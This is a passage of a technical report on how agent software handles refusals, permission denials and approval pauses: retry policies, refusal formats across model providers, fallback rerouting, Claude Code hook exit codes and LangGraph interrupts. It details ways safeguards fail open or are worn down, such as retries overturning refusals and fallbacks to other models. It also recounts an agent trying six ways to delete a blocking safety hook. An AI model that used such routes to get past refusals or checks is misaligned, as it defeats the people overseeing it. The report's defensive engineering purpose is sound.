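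Limiting retries to status codes 429 (too many requests) and 503 (temporarily unavailable) avoided this harm. Each model's success rate stayed within one percentage point of its rate without hidden retries. In Li's simulation, both codes always meant that the service had not carried out the request. Real services may be less consistent, and a tool that reports a denial as a 503, like the one in the invoice example, would still trigger retries.

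Idempotency keys helped more. When every service accepted them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents used the keys in nearly all runs. Most duplicates would also have escaped notice, because across eight models in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained one.

An action can be idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, and still be forbidden. Hadoop's policy checked whether a call was idempotent and then retried it after a permission failure. Deleting the frozen invoices twice would have the same effect as deleting them once, but the lawyers had forbidden any deletion.

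### Retries in agent software

None of the 70 bugs involved a language model. The Hadoop cases are closely relevant to agents whose tools use file systems and databases, because those tools can receive the same permission failures. They are only an analogy for refusals by a model, because a model may comply when the scaffold resends the same request.

Researchers have not yet counted how often agent software retries a refusal. In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) searched 200 Python projects and found 113 retry settings in 23 of them. Of the 73 that stated a maximum number of attempts, 32 allowed more than five. They were studying the load that retries place on servers, so they recorded delays and limits but not which errors led to a retry.

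*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes test software that retries a model call after any kind of error, making up to three attempts without recording each one. Each attempt samples a new response, so the agent may act differently than it would have without the error. According to the paper, this does not harm its measurements, because a run still counts as one run and the software records an error if all three attempts fail. In a deployed agent, however, the same code would retry after any refusal that arrived as an exception, without recording the refusal.

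Permission can also change between two attempts. In an example from *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026), a refund goes through but the confirmation is lost. Before the program resumes, the person who started the refund loses permission to make payments. The program has to work out whether the first refund happened and whether it may send another.

Marla and Bhatnagar tested four policies for resuming work on LangGraph and Temporal, which save a workflow's progress so that it can continue after an interruption. They combined 14 sequences of events with three kinds of payment service, which made 42 cases for each policy on each system. A case passed if the program stayed within the permissions, made no more than one refund and reported the outcome truthfully. The results were identical on both systems.

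| What the program did after an interruption | Cases passed, out of 42 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the refund again under the original permission, with a new key | 30 | 12 cases had more than one refund |
| Checked the current permission, then sent the refund again with a new key | 36 | 6 cases had more than one refund |
| Sent the refund again with the original key, without checking permission | 31 | 9 cases had more than one refund, and 6 requests went out without current permission (some cases had both problems) |
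| Looked up the first attempt and never sent the refund again | 42 | Nothing, but 6 cases ended with the outcome unknown |

All four policies blocked the 15 cases where the request was invalid before the first attempt, for example because someone had already withdrawn permission. The errors came from later attempts. Rechecking permission did not prevent duplicate refunds, and reusing the key did not prevent refunds after permission had ended, so a program that resends requests needs both safeguards.

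The experiment used no language model. The researchers work for a company that sells an agent platform, and they wrote the policies, the payment services and the checker themselves. The results show how each policy can fail, but not how LangGraph or Temporal behaves by default or how often real workflows fail in these ways.

In an agent, the model can also decide to retry, and its choice may depend on the prompt's wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. The researchers told models that a request had timed out, gave them its valid key and explained that reusing the key was safe. They also showed the models a second, invalid key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid key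 an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna used the invalid key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time. The study covered only four simple software tasks.

A person's approval may also cover only one attempt. *NOMOS* (2026), a study of software that checks an agent's tool calls against written policies, describes a customer who confirmed a flight booking. The first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the agent retried without asking the customer again. The software blocked the second attempt because the policy required confirmation immediately before each booking, and the first attempt had used up the customer's approval. The agent then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a summary that named the rule.

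## How model services and gateways report and reroute refusals

Hadoop's retry code received permission failures as errors, though it often misread them. A refusal from a model service may not arrive as an error. Model providers publish the format of their refusals, and some offer ways to send a refused request to another model.

### A refusal inside a successful reply

When a safety classifier blocks a request to a Claude model, Anthropic's service replies with HTTP status 200 (success) and puts the refusal in the body. In shortened form:

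```
{ "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": { "category": "cyber", "explanation": "..." } }
```

The `stop_reason` field records why the model stopped generating text. Its usual values are `end_turn`, when the model has finished its reply, and `tool_use`, when it is requesting a tool's result. A refusal also has fields for an explanation and a category, which names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Either field can be empty, so Anthropic advises developers to test `stop_reason` itself. The earlier version of the refusal reply did not include a category or explanation.

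Suppose an agent reviews software packages for security flaws every night, and its code checks only the status before reading the text:

```
reply = send(request)
if reply.status != 200: raise ServiceError
findings = text_of(reply)              # "" after a refusal
if findings == "": report("no flaws found")
```

A classifier blocks the review of one package, because looking for flaws can resemble preparing an attack. The response has status 200, so the code raises no error. Its content is empty, so `findings` is an empty string and the last line reports that the package has no flaws. Anthropic warns that monitoring that counts errors would miss this too, and recommends recording every refusal as a separate event.

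Some sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* would also fail to catch a refusal. The page tells developers to check `stop_reason` every time, and one sample has a branch for refusals. Another sample runs tools when the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns any other reply as the final response, so the calling code would have to check for a refusal. When a reply reaches the length limit, a third sample saves the text and asks the model to continue. If a classifier blocked the second request, the code would return the first part as though it were the complete answer.

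Testing for empty content is not a reliable way to detect refusals. A classifier can stop the model partway through a reply, so the application receives some text along with the refusal, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. Claude also sometimes returns an empty reply with `end_turn` because it has nothing to add, and Anthropic suggests sending a "Please continue" message as a last resort. A handler that checked only for empty content would also send that message after a refusal that contained no text.

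Anthropic's other products report refusals differently. In a batch, where an application submits many requests together, a refused request has the result type `succeeded`. For Managed Agents, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to check either the stop reason or the stop details for a refusal. However, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, and its details can be empty. If both happened on one turn, neither field would show the refusal.

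All of this concerns classifiers. When the Claude model itself refuses, its reply is ordinary text, and no field marks it as a refusal. Input that fails validation gets a third format, an error with status 400. Anthropic promised on an earlier page to bring all of these under `stop_reason`, but the current page still lists three formats.

### How OpenAI and Google report refusals

In OpenAI's response format, a message is a list of parts, and each part is either text or a refusal with an explanation. A separate field gives the reason a response is incomplete, such as `content_filter` or `max_output_tokens`. Code that handles every incomplete response by asking for more text would treat a filtered reply as if it had reached the token limit.

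OpenAI also reports some refusals as errors. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, a request that looks suspicious can produce an error with the code `cyber_policy`, sometimes partway through a stream (a reply sent piece by piece as the model writes it). OpenAI may also delay a stream while it runs extra checks. If a check fails, the request stops before any text appears, and a program waiting for text could mistake this for a stalled connection.

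An OpenAI feature lets developers require replies in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read easily. OpenAI lists detectable refusals among the feature's benefits, but one of its samples responds to any missing content with the error "The response did not contain JSON output." If the content is missing because the model refused, this error reports the refusal as a formatting problem, which programs often handle by asking again.

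Warnings have their own fields. When an OpenAI model controls a computer, its request to click or type can arrive with a list of pending safety checks. The developer's code can then return a list of the checks the developer has acknowledged, but one line of code could copy the first list into the second without anyone reading it. OpenAI also issues alerts about possible unintended data transfers or destructive activity. Each alert has a `request_paused` field, which shows whether OpenAI registered a block on the request. OpenAI cautions that a registered block does not confirm that the response stopped running, so a dashboard that displayed the field as "paused" could be wrong.

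Google's two interfaces for its Gemini models report safety blocks differently. The newer one, the Interactions API, returns an error with status 400 and the code `safety`, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The older one, `generateContent`, returns a reply with the finish reason `SAFETY`, and Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filter clears the reply's content. A post in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives the status for such blocks as 200. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that the older interface still works. A developer who switches to the newer one has to handle refusals in the code that catches errors instead of the code that reads replies.

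Google also uses status 400 for malformed requests and billing problems, so a handler has to read the error code as well to identify a refusal. Google lists eleven codes for blocked output, including some for copyright and unsupported languages, and its advice for all of them is to modify the input and retry. The safety error's message includes this advice, so copying the message into an agent's prompt would encourage the agent to reword the request.

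In Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, a safety block on background work sets the status to `failed` and puts the code in a list of errors. The API reference describes this list as holding "diagnostic faults / platform errors". An orchestrator that reads only the status cannot tell a refusal from a crash.

| Source of the refusal | What the application receives | Where the refusal appears |
|---|---|---|
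| Claude's safety classifier | Reply with status 200 | `stop_reason` is `refusal` |
| The Claude model itself | Ordinary text reply | Only in the wording |
| OpenAI model | Message with a refusal part | The part's type is `refusal` |
| OpenAI content filter | Incomplete response | The reason is `content_filter` |
| OpenAI cybersecurity check | Error | The code is `cyber_policy` |
| Gemini filter, newer interface | Error with status 400 | The code is `safety` |
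| Gemini filter, older interface | Reply with status 200 | `finishReason` is `SAFETY` |

The form a refusal takes can depend on the host as well as the model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, Microsoft's own filters can block a request to an OpenAI model and return an error that names the category. A scaffold that works with several providers must translate each format separately, and if one translation is missing, a refusal can show up as an empty answer or an ordinary fault.

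### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Anthropic can send a blocked request to another Claude model within a single call. The developer has to turn this on, and it works as follows:

1. The application sends a request to Claude Fable 5, for example, with a `fallbacks` setting. The setting is either `"default"` or a list of up to three models.
2. A safety classifier blocks the request and, in most cases, assigns a category.
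3. With `"default"`, the service looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. With a list, it takes the first model listed. If the category has no recommended model, the application gets the refusal.
4. The service runs the same request on the chosen model. If that model also declines, the service tries the next one on the list.
5. The application receives one reply, from the model that answered. If every model declined, it receives the last refusal.

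In outline, the reply after a successful fallback contains:

```
model          claude-opus-4-8
content        1. fallback block: claude-fable-5 handed over to claude-opus-4-8
                  (trigger: a refusal in the category "cyber")
               2. text block: the answer
stop_reason    end_turn
usage record   1. claude-fable-5, entry type "message"
               2. claude-opus-4-8, entry type "fallback_message"
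```

The stop reason is now `end_turn`, so code that correctly tests for `refusal` doesn't detect the refusal. The fallback block and the usage record, which lists every attempt, still show it, but many programs would miss both. Anthropic's own sample code reads only the text blocks in a reply, so it skips the fallback block, and developers may look at the usage record only to track costs.

Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback. If the Claude model itself refuses in plain text, that refusal stands. Rate limits and server errors also go back to the application unchanged, so the service doesn't treat faults as refusals. If the fallback model is overloaded, the service returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly.

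If a classifier intervenes after the application has received part of a streamed response, the fallback model continues from that text in the same stream. The stream's first event identifies the original model, so a program that records the model from that event logs the wrong one. If the response is not streamed, the fallback model starts again without the partial text.

After a fallback, the service sends further requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These turns have no fallback block, because no classifier blocked anything on them. In a 20-turn conversation with a refusal on the third turn, a program that counts fallback blocks could find only one, although the fallback model wrote 18 replies. The usage record still shows that the fallback model answered, because it contains a `fallback_message` entry and no entry for the model the application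 requested.

The setting also applies to only one request, so model calls made by tools, subagents and retry handlers each need their own. In a single job, the service might reroute the main agent's refused request but return an empty response to a subagent's identical request.

### Whether the refusal category survives

The category matters because different refusals call for different responses. For example, Anthropic recommends a fallback model for cybersecurity refusals but none for refused requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning.

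According to Anthropic, the fallback block's `trigger` field contains the refusal's category, or an empty value if the refusal had none. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, which documents the institute's model-testing software, Inspect, instead states that Anthropic's service does not report the category when a fallback succeeds.

Anthropic's account is probably correct for the current service, since Anthropic runs it and its example reply contains the field. Inspect's description may be out of date. It describes the declined attempt as free in one place but explains elsewhere that Anthropic charges for some categories. Or it may cover only the usage record, whose entries in Anthropic's example have no category. Either way, developers who rely on Inspect's description would not look for the category. When later turns go straight to the fallback model, the reply has no fallback block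 to hold a category.

The disagreement affects Inspect's cost limit. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request only if the category is biology, the development of competing AI models or the extraction of a model's reasoning. Inspect treats the category as unavailable after a fallback, so it leaves these charges out of its estimate. A test can therefore spend more than the amount at which the limit should halt it.

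### LiteLLM's separate route for content-policy errors

A gateway is software that passes an application's requests to several model services through one interface. LiteLLM, a widely used example, also reroutes requests that fail. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes three lists of backup models:

```
content_policy_fallbacks     # a provider's content policy blocked the request
context_window_fallbacks     # the prompt was too long
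fallbacks                    # all remaining errors, such as rate limits
```

LiteLLM translates content-policy errors from different providers into one error type, so a developer can handle refusals differently from outages. Hadoop's retry policy made no such distinction for permission failures. But a refusal inside a successful reply would trigger the developer's refusal handling only if LiteLLM first converted it into an error.

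LiteLLM also controls the choice of substitute model less than Anthropic's default mode does. Anthropic recommends a model for each category and declines some requests outright. LiteLLM lets the developer pick the backup, and one of its examples sends requests blocked by a model on Azure to a Claude model. The second provider has its own policy and safeguards, so its answer does not show whether the first provider was wrong to refuse.

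For each request, LiteLLM logs the number of fallback attempts and the model group that the application originally requested. Neither field contains the reason for the fallback, so their values would be the same after a content-policy refusal as after an outage.

LiteLLM also lets developers write a rule that checks a model's text and marks the call as failed, which can trigger a fallback. Such a rule can cover plain-text refusals, which don't trigger Anthropic's fallback. The gateway would then treat the model's decision to refuse as a fault. A rule that looks for particular words could also mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal.

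A fallback model may receive less information about the task than the model it replaces. When LiteLLM switches providers, it drops the encrypted record of the first model's reasoning but sometimes keeps a readable summary. Anthropic also drops reasoning that the fallback model cannot read. If the first model mentioned a danger only in its reasoning, the fallback model might continue the task without that warning.

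### How Inspect records and retries refusals

Researchers use Inspect to test models on tasks and score the results. Inspect reports a Claude classifier's refusal with the stop reason `content_filter` and keeps the category and explanation in a separate field. By default, it treats the refusal as an ordinary output, so the agent stops and Inspect scores the task, usually at zero. According to UK AISI, this score is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

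When researchers measure whether a model can find security flaws, giving a refusal the same zero as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is. With fallback turned on, the score may reflect the work of two models. Inspect records each fallback, including later turns sent straight to the substitute model, so researchers who check can find the affected tasks.

Developers can use the `retry_refusals` setting to set how many times Inspect can retry refusals at each step. The default is zero for the built-in `react` agent and three for the built-in `deepagent`.

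They can also turn on `fail_on_refusal`, which raises a `ModelRefusalError` and marks the task as an error instead of a zero. If the developer has allowed N retries, Inspect raises the error only after N + 1 refusals in a row. The error includes the category, but it can still get lost when Inspect is testing somebody else's scaffold in the same process:

```
try: reply = model.generate(prompt)
except Exception: reply = ""            # also catches ModelRefusalError
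```

When the scaffold's error handler discards a refusal, the agent continues with an empty reply. Inspect avoids this if the scaffold runs in a sandbox, separate from the testing software. Inspect then enforces the refusal from outside the sandbox, marking the task as an error however the scaffold responds.

Inspect's general setting for retrying failed tasks treats a refusal like any other error, so retries at different levels can multiply. With three retries for each step and one retry of the whole task, a refused step could run eight times. By default, the first error of any kind also stops the whole test, so a developer who wants to record refusals and continue has to change a second setting.

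### How retries wear down a refusal

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability *r* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. With one retry, the request is still refused only if the model refuses twice, which has probability *r* × *r*. With N retries, the model must refuse all N + 1 attempts, which has probability *r*^(N+1).

| Chance of refusal on each attempt | No retries | One retry | Three retries | Nine retries |
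|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.904 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.349 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

With a 90% chance of refusal, one request in ten gets through on the first attempt. With three retries, the `deepagent` default, about one in three gets through (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344), even if the request is never reworded.

Models sometimes refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. It ran each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and random seed, which fixes the random choices. Another model then judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. For 32% of prompts, the judgement changed at least once across the 20 combinations. Overall, Llama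 refused 83.1% of the time.

These figures also show how the simple formula can mislead. If every prompt had the same 83.1% chance of refusal, only 2.5% of prompts would produce 20 refusals in a row (0.831²⁰). The true share was at least 51%. The result was the same every time for 68% of prompts, and at most 16.9% of prompts could have consistently avoided refusal, because only 16.9% of responses were not refusals. The remaining 51% (68 − 16.9) must have drawn a refusal every time. Retrying would not help with those prompts, but it could overturn many refusals among prompts whose results varied.

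The share of changeable prompts fell from 32% to 27.3% when a different model was the judge, so some apparent changes may reflect the judge's errors. The experiment covered text refusals by one small model, so the 32% is not an estimate for newer models or for the separate classifiers that protect Claude.

Attempts are not independent when something carries over from one to the next. A classifier that always returns the same result for the same input will refuse every identical retry. Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and that refusals continue while the refused turn remains in the conversation. For such requests, three retries mostly add delay and cost.

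The formula also fails when the attempts differ. An agent may change its request after reading an error message, and a fallback uses a different model. For a chain of models, the chance that a request ends in refusal is the first model's refusal rate multiplied by the second model's refusal rate on the requests the first refused, and so on. If the first model refuses 90% of a set of requests and the second refuses half of those, 45% of the requests end in refusal. Whether the drop from 90% to 45% makes the system less safe depends on why the first model refused.

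### The case for fallback

Many refusals are mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the Fable safeguards as intentionally broad and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity. The safeguards also block a large fraction of biology questions that could serve helpful or harmful purposes, including ones about drug design. OpenAI also says its cybersecurity checks may sometimes flag legitimate research or defensive work.

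False positives are a particular problem for agents because the classifiers check everything the model reads. A web page, a file or a search result can trigger a block even if the user's request is harmless. Without a fallback, one such block could end a long job.

Anthropic's billing gives some indication of which refusals are more reliable. Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output only in the three categories where it measures few false positives, which do not include cybersecurity. The charges are meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The documentation gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much more reliable those refusals are.

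The other argument is that a refusal can be specific to one model. Anthropic sets safeguards according to what each model can do, because a request that would be dangerous with a very capable model may be acceptable with a weaker one. When a request to one of the Fable models is blocked, Anthropic currently sends it to Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Those models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. In this design, the first refusal means that the strongest model should not do the work, so sending the request to a fallback model does not override it.

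That reasoning applies only when somebody has judged which model may take over which category of request. A general list of backup models, written to keep an application running during outages, involves no such judgement. If a database refuses to delete frozen invoices, trying another model makes no sense either, because the refusal concerns the action and applies to any model.

The argument also depends on people being able to see the switch. Claude's apps notify the user and label which model answered, and the conversation stays on that model until the user changes it. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. An application built on Anthropic's service receives the handoff as data, and its users learn of the switch only if the developer displays it. If an agent runs overnight, nobody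 is there to respond to a pause, so its developer has to decide beforehand which refused requests may go to another model and which should end the job.

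## How permission checks and stop commands cross process boundaries

A model service can return a refusal as a structured reply with a category and an explanation. A permission check that runs as a separate program can often report its result only through a numeric exit code (0 to 255) and the text it prints. Stop commands pose a further problem because they must reach every process doing the work.

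### Exit codes in Claude Code hooks

In Claude Code, the hooks that inspect tool calls are usually small separate programs. Claude Code starts the hook before the tool runs, sends it a description of the call and waits for it to exit. Anthropic documents three outcomes:

- Exit code 0 means that the hook has no objection. The call still has to pass the normal permission rules.
- Exit code 2 blocks the call, and Claude Code gives the model the hook's error message as the reason.
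- Any other code is normally a "non-blocking error". Claude Code shows the user a notice, and the call goes ahead.

By convention, Unix programs exit with 0 after a success and 1 after a failure, so a programmer working from habit could easily end a veto with `exit 1`. Suppose the company with the frozen invoices adds this hook:

```
if command_deletes_frozen_records; then
    echo "Blocked: records under legal hold" >&2    # print an error message
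    exit 1
fi
```

The hook matches the forbidden command and prints the right reason, but Claude Code runs the command anyway. The user sees "Failed with non-blocking status code: Blocked: records under legal hold", which a hurried reader could take as confirmation that the hook worked. Changing `exit 1` to `exit 2` makes the hook block the command.

A hook that never starts doesn't block anything either. If somebody mistypes the path to the hook, the shell exits with code 127. *Exit Status*, in GNU's Bash manual, lists 127 for a command that Bash cannot find and 126 for one it cannot execute. Claude Code treats both as non-blocking errors, so every call goes ahead unchecked. A notice appears, but nobody may be there to read it during an overnight job.

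### A syntax error that blocked every tool

Yurukusa's *My Safety Tool Locked Me Out of My Own AI Session* describes the opposite failure. Yurukusa had built a program that turned a list of safety rules into a Bash script, which ran as a hook. The script contained a syntax error, so Bash exited with code 2, which Claude Code treated as a veto. The hook applied to every tool, so for two hours the agent could not read, write, search or run commands.

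The agent could not repair the hook because every repair needed a blocked tool. It tried six ways of deleting, moving or overwriting the script, and a separate hook also protected the folder. A person then asked a different agent, Codex, to delete the script, which took ten seconds. This is a single undated account, apparently narrated by the agent itself, but Anthropic's rule for exit code 2 would produce this lockout.

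The result depended on two sets of codes happening to match. GNU's manual specifies only that Bash exits with a non-zero code after a syntax error. If Bash had used 1, the broken script would have let every call through.

Other small mistakes in a hook can either block a call or let it through. When a script doesn't set an exit code, Bash returns the code of the last command it ran. Bash's built-in commands return 2 when misused, so misusing one on a hook's last line blocks the call. A misspelt program name on the same line returns 127 and lets the call through.

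### The onFailure setting

Claude Code now has a setting that blocks an action when a hook fails. According to Anthropic, the setting, `"onFailure": "block"`, requires version 2.1.295 or later and works for hooks that run a command or contact a web service. A hook fails if it cannot start, exits with a code other than 0 or 2, times out or prints invalid JSON. A hook that contacts a web service also fails if the connection fails or the service returns an error status.

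The table shows the results for a command hook that runs before a tool call. "Goes ahead" means the call continues to the normal permission rules.

| What the hook does | Exit code | Setting absent | Set to "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing wrong | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Vetoes the call with the documented code | 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Vetoes the call with the wrong code and a text message | 1 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
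| Cannot start because the path is wrong | 127 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Contains a syntax error, as in Yurukusa's case | 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Runs out of time | None | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Catches its own error and exits normally | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In the last row, the hook swallows the error itself:

```
try: if is_dangerous(call): exit(2)
except AnyError: pass
exit(0)
```

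If `is_dangerous` crashes, the handler hides the crash and the hook exits with 0. Claude Code can't detect the crash, so `onFailure` has no effect.

On Windows, the default also depends on whether Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell, is installed. Without it, a failed command hook can block a tool call even when `onFailure` is not set. If somebody later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same broken hook may let calls through. A hook that fails closed when a developer tests it on one machine could therefore fail open on another. Setting `onFailure` explicitly avoids this.

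Claude Code also handles hook timeouts inconsistently. Before most actions, a command hook has ten minutes by default to finish. If it takes longer, Claude Code discards its output and continues to the normal permission rules. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers write a hook as a function inside their own program. If that function times out, Claude Code blocks the call. Anthropic has an equivalent rule for functions that check a user's prompts, because such a function may be a policy gate that "must not fail open". The same reason applies to a command hook that enforces a policy, but its developer has to request blocking on timeout.

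### Vetoes that Claude Code cannot read

Instead of exiting with 2, a hook can exit with 0 and print its decision as JSON. In shortened form, a denial looks like this:

```
{ "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "records under legal hold" } }
```

Claude Code recognises the decision only if the hook prints nothing else. Anthropic describes hooks that fail because the user's shell prints a line of text whenever it starts. The output then begins with that line, so Claude Code treats all of it as plain text and takes the exit code of 0 to mean "no objection". The user sees no error, and `onFailure` doesn't help because Claude Code doesn't count plain text as a failure. Claude Code also ignores a `permissionDecision` outside the inner object, again without showing an error in the conversation. In both cases, the evidence is in a debug log that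 the developer has to turn on.

A hook's JSON can also take effect when the developer doesn't expect it to. According to Anthropic's reference, if a hook prints valid JSON and exits with 1, Claude Code follows the JSON and ignores the exit code, unless `onFailure` is set to "block". A hook that prints an approval and then crashes can therefore still approve the call. Yurukusa's *Hook Exit Codes* states instead that Claude Code reads JSON only after exit code 0.

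A veto can disappear inside the hook as well. Suppose that a hook runs a policy check and then uploads some usage data:

```
policy-check.sh            # exits with 2 to veto the call
upload-metrics.sh &        # starts in the background
```

The hook returns the exit code of its last command, which is 0 because the upload started successfully. Anthropic's sample code adds `|| exit $?` to the first line, so if the check fails, the hook stops there and returns the check's exit code.

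When a hook runs on a web service, Claude Code by default treats any status outside the success range as a hook failure and lets the tool run. A policy server might naturally answer a forbidden request with status 403, which would not block the call. To block it, the server must return a success status and put the denial in the response body. Anthropic returns refusals by its safety classifiers the same way.

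### Checks that run too late or not at all

Exit code 2 blocks an action only on some events. A hook that runs after a tool has finished can send the model a warning but cannot undo the action. On `PermissionRequest`, which occurs when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, exit code 2 has no effect and Claude Code still asks the user. If `onFailure` is set to "block", a hook that crashes with code 1 on this event denies the request, but a hook that deliberately exits with 2 does not.

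Exit code 2 has the opposite of its usual effect on the `Stop` event, which occurs when the model finishes responding. There, it keeps the agent working. To halt the agent, a developer has to return `"continue": false` instead. Claude Code overrides a `Stop` hook after the hook blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between. An agent that calls a tool after each block never reaches that limit, so a faulty hook could still keep it running.

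Developers can also run a hook in the background. This saves time, but the hook can't block the tool call because the call doesn't wait for its result. One version of the setting wakes the model if the hook exits with code 2, but the action may already have taken effect. `onFailure` does nothing in either version. Background hooks are reasonable for running slow tests on code that the agent can fix afterwards, but not for checking whether it should delete records.

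Some actions bypass hooks. A hook on Claude Code's file-editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. A skill, which is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task, can include its own hooks. The skills from one source can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session, and a skill that exceeds the limit runs without any of its hooks. That limit is unlikely to matter often, but a skill that loses its safety checks should arguably not run. Anthropic recommends the permission system, not hooks with filters, for rules that must always hold.

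When several hooks check the same call, Claude Code applies the most restrictive decision, so one hook's approval cannot override another's block. Hadoop's handler did the reverse by ranking a decision to retry above a decision to fail. In Claude Code, however, a plugin that runs inside the program can approve a call that a hook blocked, unless the computer has centrally managed settings or the user is signed in through certain business logins.

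### Whether a broken check should block

Yurukusa's lockout is a good argument against failing closed everywhere. The broken hook protected nothing, stopped all work for two hours and prevented its own repair. Failing open would have avoided this, and is the better choice for a hook that only formats code.

But the lockout was obvious at once. With a mistyped path, work continues normally, and the missing check may go unnoticed until the agent does something the check should have prevented. If that action is hard to undo, as with the frozen invoices, losing two hours is much less harmful.

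The hook also covered every tool, which made the lockout worse. If it had covered only shell commands, the agent could still have read the script to find the error. Yurukusa now checks each script for syntax errors before installing it, which prevents the problem without weakening the hook.

Another of Yurukusa's remedies is a program outside Claude Code that looks every five minutes for hooks with syntax errors and moves them to a folder for disabled hooks. This ends a lockout quickly, but it also makes a hook that fails closed fail open, so the calls it was supposed to check go ahead. A safer version would alert a person and keep blocking the most harmful actions.

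The repair worked because Claude Code's hooks didn't apply to Codex, so Codex could delete the script. That was helpful because the block was a mistake, but Codex would have deleted a working hook just as easily if given the same request.

Anthropic's documentation describes what Claude Code does when a hook fails, but not how often hooks fail or how many developers use exit code 1 by mistake. Yurukusa's account shows that at least one accidental block has happened.

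### Denials that come back as ordinary tool results

The service that a tool contacts can still deny a call that has passed every hook. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool reports its own errors in the `isError` field, but the receiving code has to act on it. Claude Code can use an MCP tool as a hook. If that tool returns `isError: true`, Claude Code records a non-blocking error and continues, so a call goes through when a security scanner fails this way. Anthropic does not document `onFailure` for hooks of this type.

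Without a separate field, a scaffold may have to search the text for signs of an error. GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* reports a bug of this kind in the company's own agent software. An agent tried to create a merge request, which is a proposal to add code changes to a project, and the server refused with status 403. In simplified form, the tool's code was:

```
try: return create_merge_request()
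except AnyError as e: return {"error": text_of(e)}
```

The scaffold checked for errors by searching the returned text for five patterns, such as "tool exception occurred due to". The scaffold's own error handler writes those phrases, but this tool had caught the exception before it reached that handler, so the text matched none of the patterns. The scaffold logged a success, sent the user interface a success event and moved to the next step, although no merge request existed.

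The tool returned a readable error and the scaffold recognised every phrase on its list, as their programmers intended. The report names five tools that caught their own errors in the same way and states that others did too. GitLab proposes auditing the tools and making them pass errors on. The report does not count how many agent runs the bug affected.

### Pauses for approval that an error handler can catch

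Some frameworks pause an agent by raising an exception, so code written for faults can catch the pause. LangGraph, one of the systems that Marla and Bhatnagar tested with refunds, has a function called `interrupt` that asks a person for a decision. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains how it works:

1. The agent's code calls `interrupt` with a question.
2. The function raises a special exception.
3. The exception passes up through the code until LangGraph's runtime catches it.
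4. The runtime saves the agent's state and waits, for as long as necessary, until the application supplies an answer.
5. The runtime runs that step of the agent again from the beginning, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer.

A broad error handler breaks the third step. For example:

```
rejected = False
try: rejected = (interrupt("Delete these invoices?") == "no")
except Exception as e: log(e)
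if not rejected: delete(invoices)
```

The handler catches the special exception and logs it, so the runtime never receives the request to pause and nobody sees the question. `rejected` is still false, so the code deletes the invoices. If the programmer had started with `approved = False` and deleted only after an approval, the code would have kept the invoices even though the pause was lost. LangChain tells developers to call `interrupt` before the `try` block or to catch only specific errors.

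When the step repeats after the person answers, code before the `interrupt` call runs again, so a charge placed there could go through twice. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by order. If an agent asks for approval of each deletion on a list and the list changes while it waits, the approval for one item could apply to whichever item now has its position.

Strands Agents, another framework, also represents a pause for human input as a subclass of Python's `Exception`. An `except Exception` handler can catch this pause too, if the exception reaches the handler.

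### Why Python moved its cancellation exception

Python once had the same problem with cancellation. Its `asyncio` library, which lets one program switch between many tasks, cancels a task by raising `CancelledError` inside it. This exception used to be a subclass of `Exception`, so code that used `except Exception` to survive network faults also caught cancellations, and the task could keep running.

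Selivanov (2018) wrote on Python's bug tracker that at least eight people at three conferences that summer had described hard-to-debug problems with `except Exception` catching `CancelledError`. These conversations are not evidence of how common the problem was, but they persuaded Selivanov to reverse an earlier decision and support a change. The tracker records the change in May 2019. Since version 3.8, `CancelledError` has been a subclass of `BaseException` instead of `Exception`, so `except Exception` no longer catches it.

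```
try: download(file)
except Exception: retry()         # no longer catches a cancellation
except BaseException: retry()     # would still catch one
```

The new exception family protects cancellations from the most common kind of broad handler, but some handlers can still catch them. Python's *bpo-37651*, a documentation update made after the change, keeps the instruction that code catching a cancellation must almost always re-raise it.

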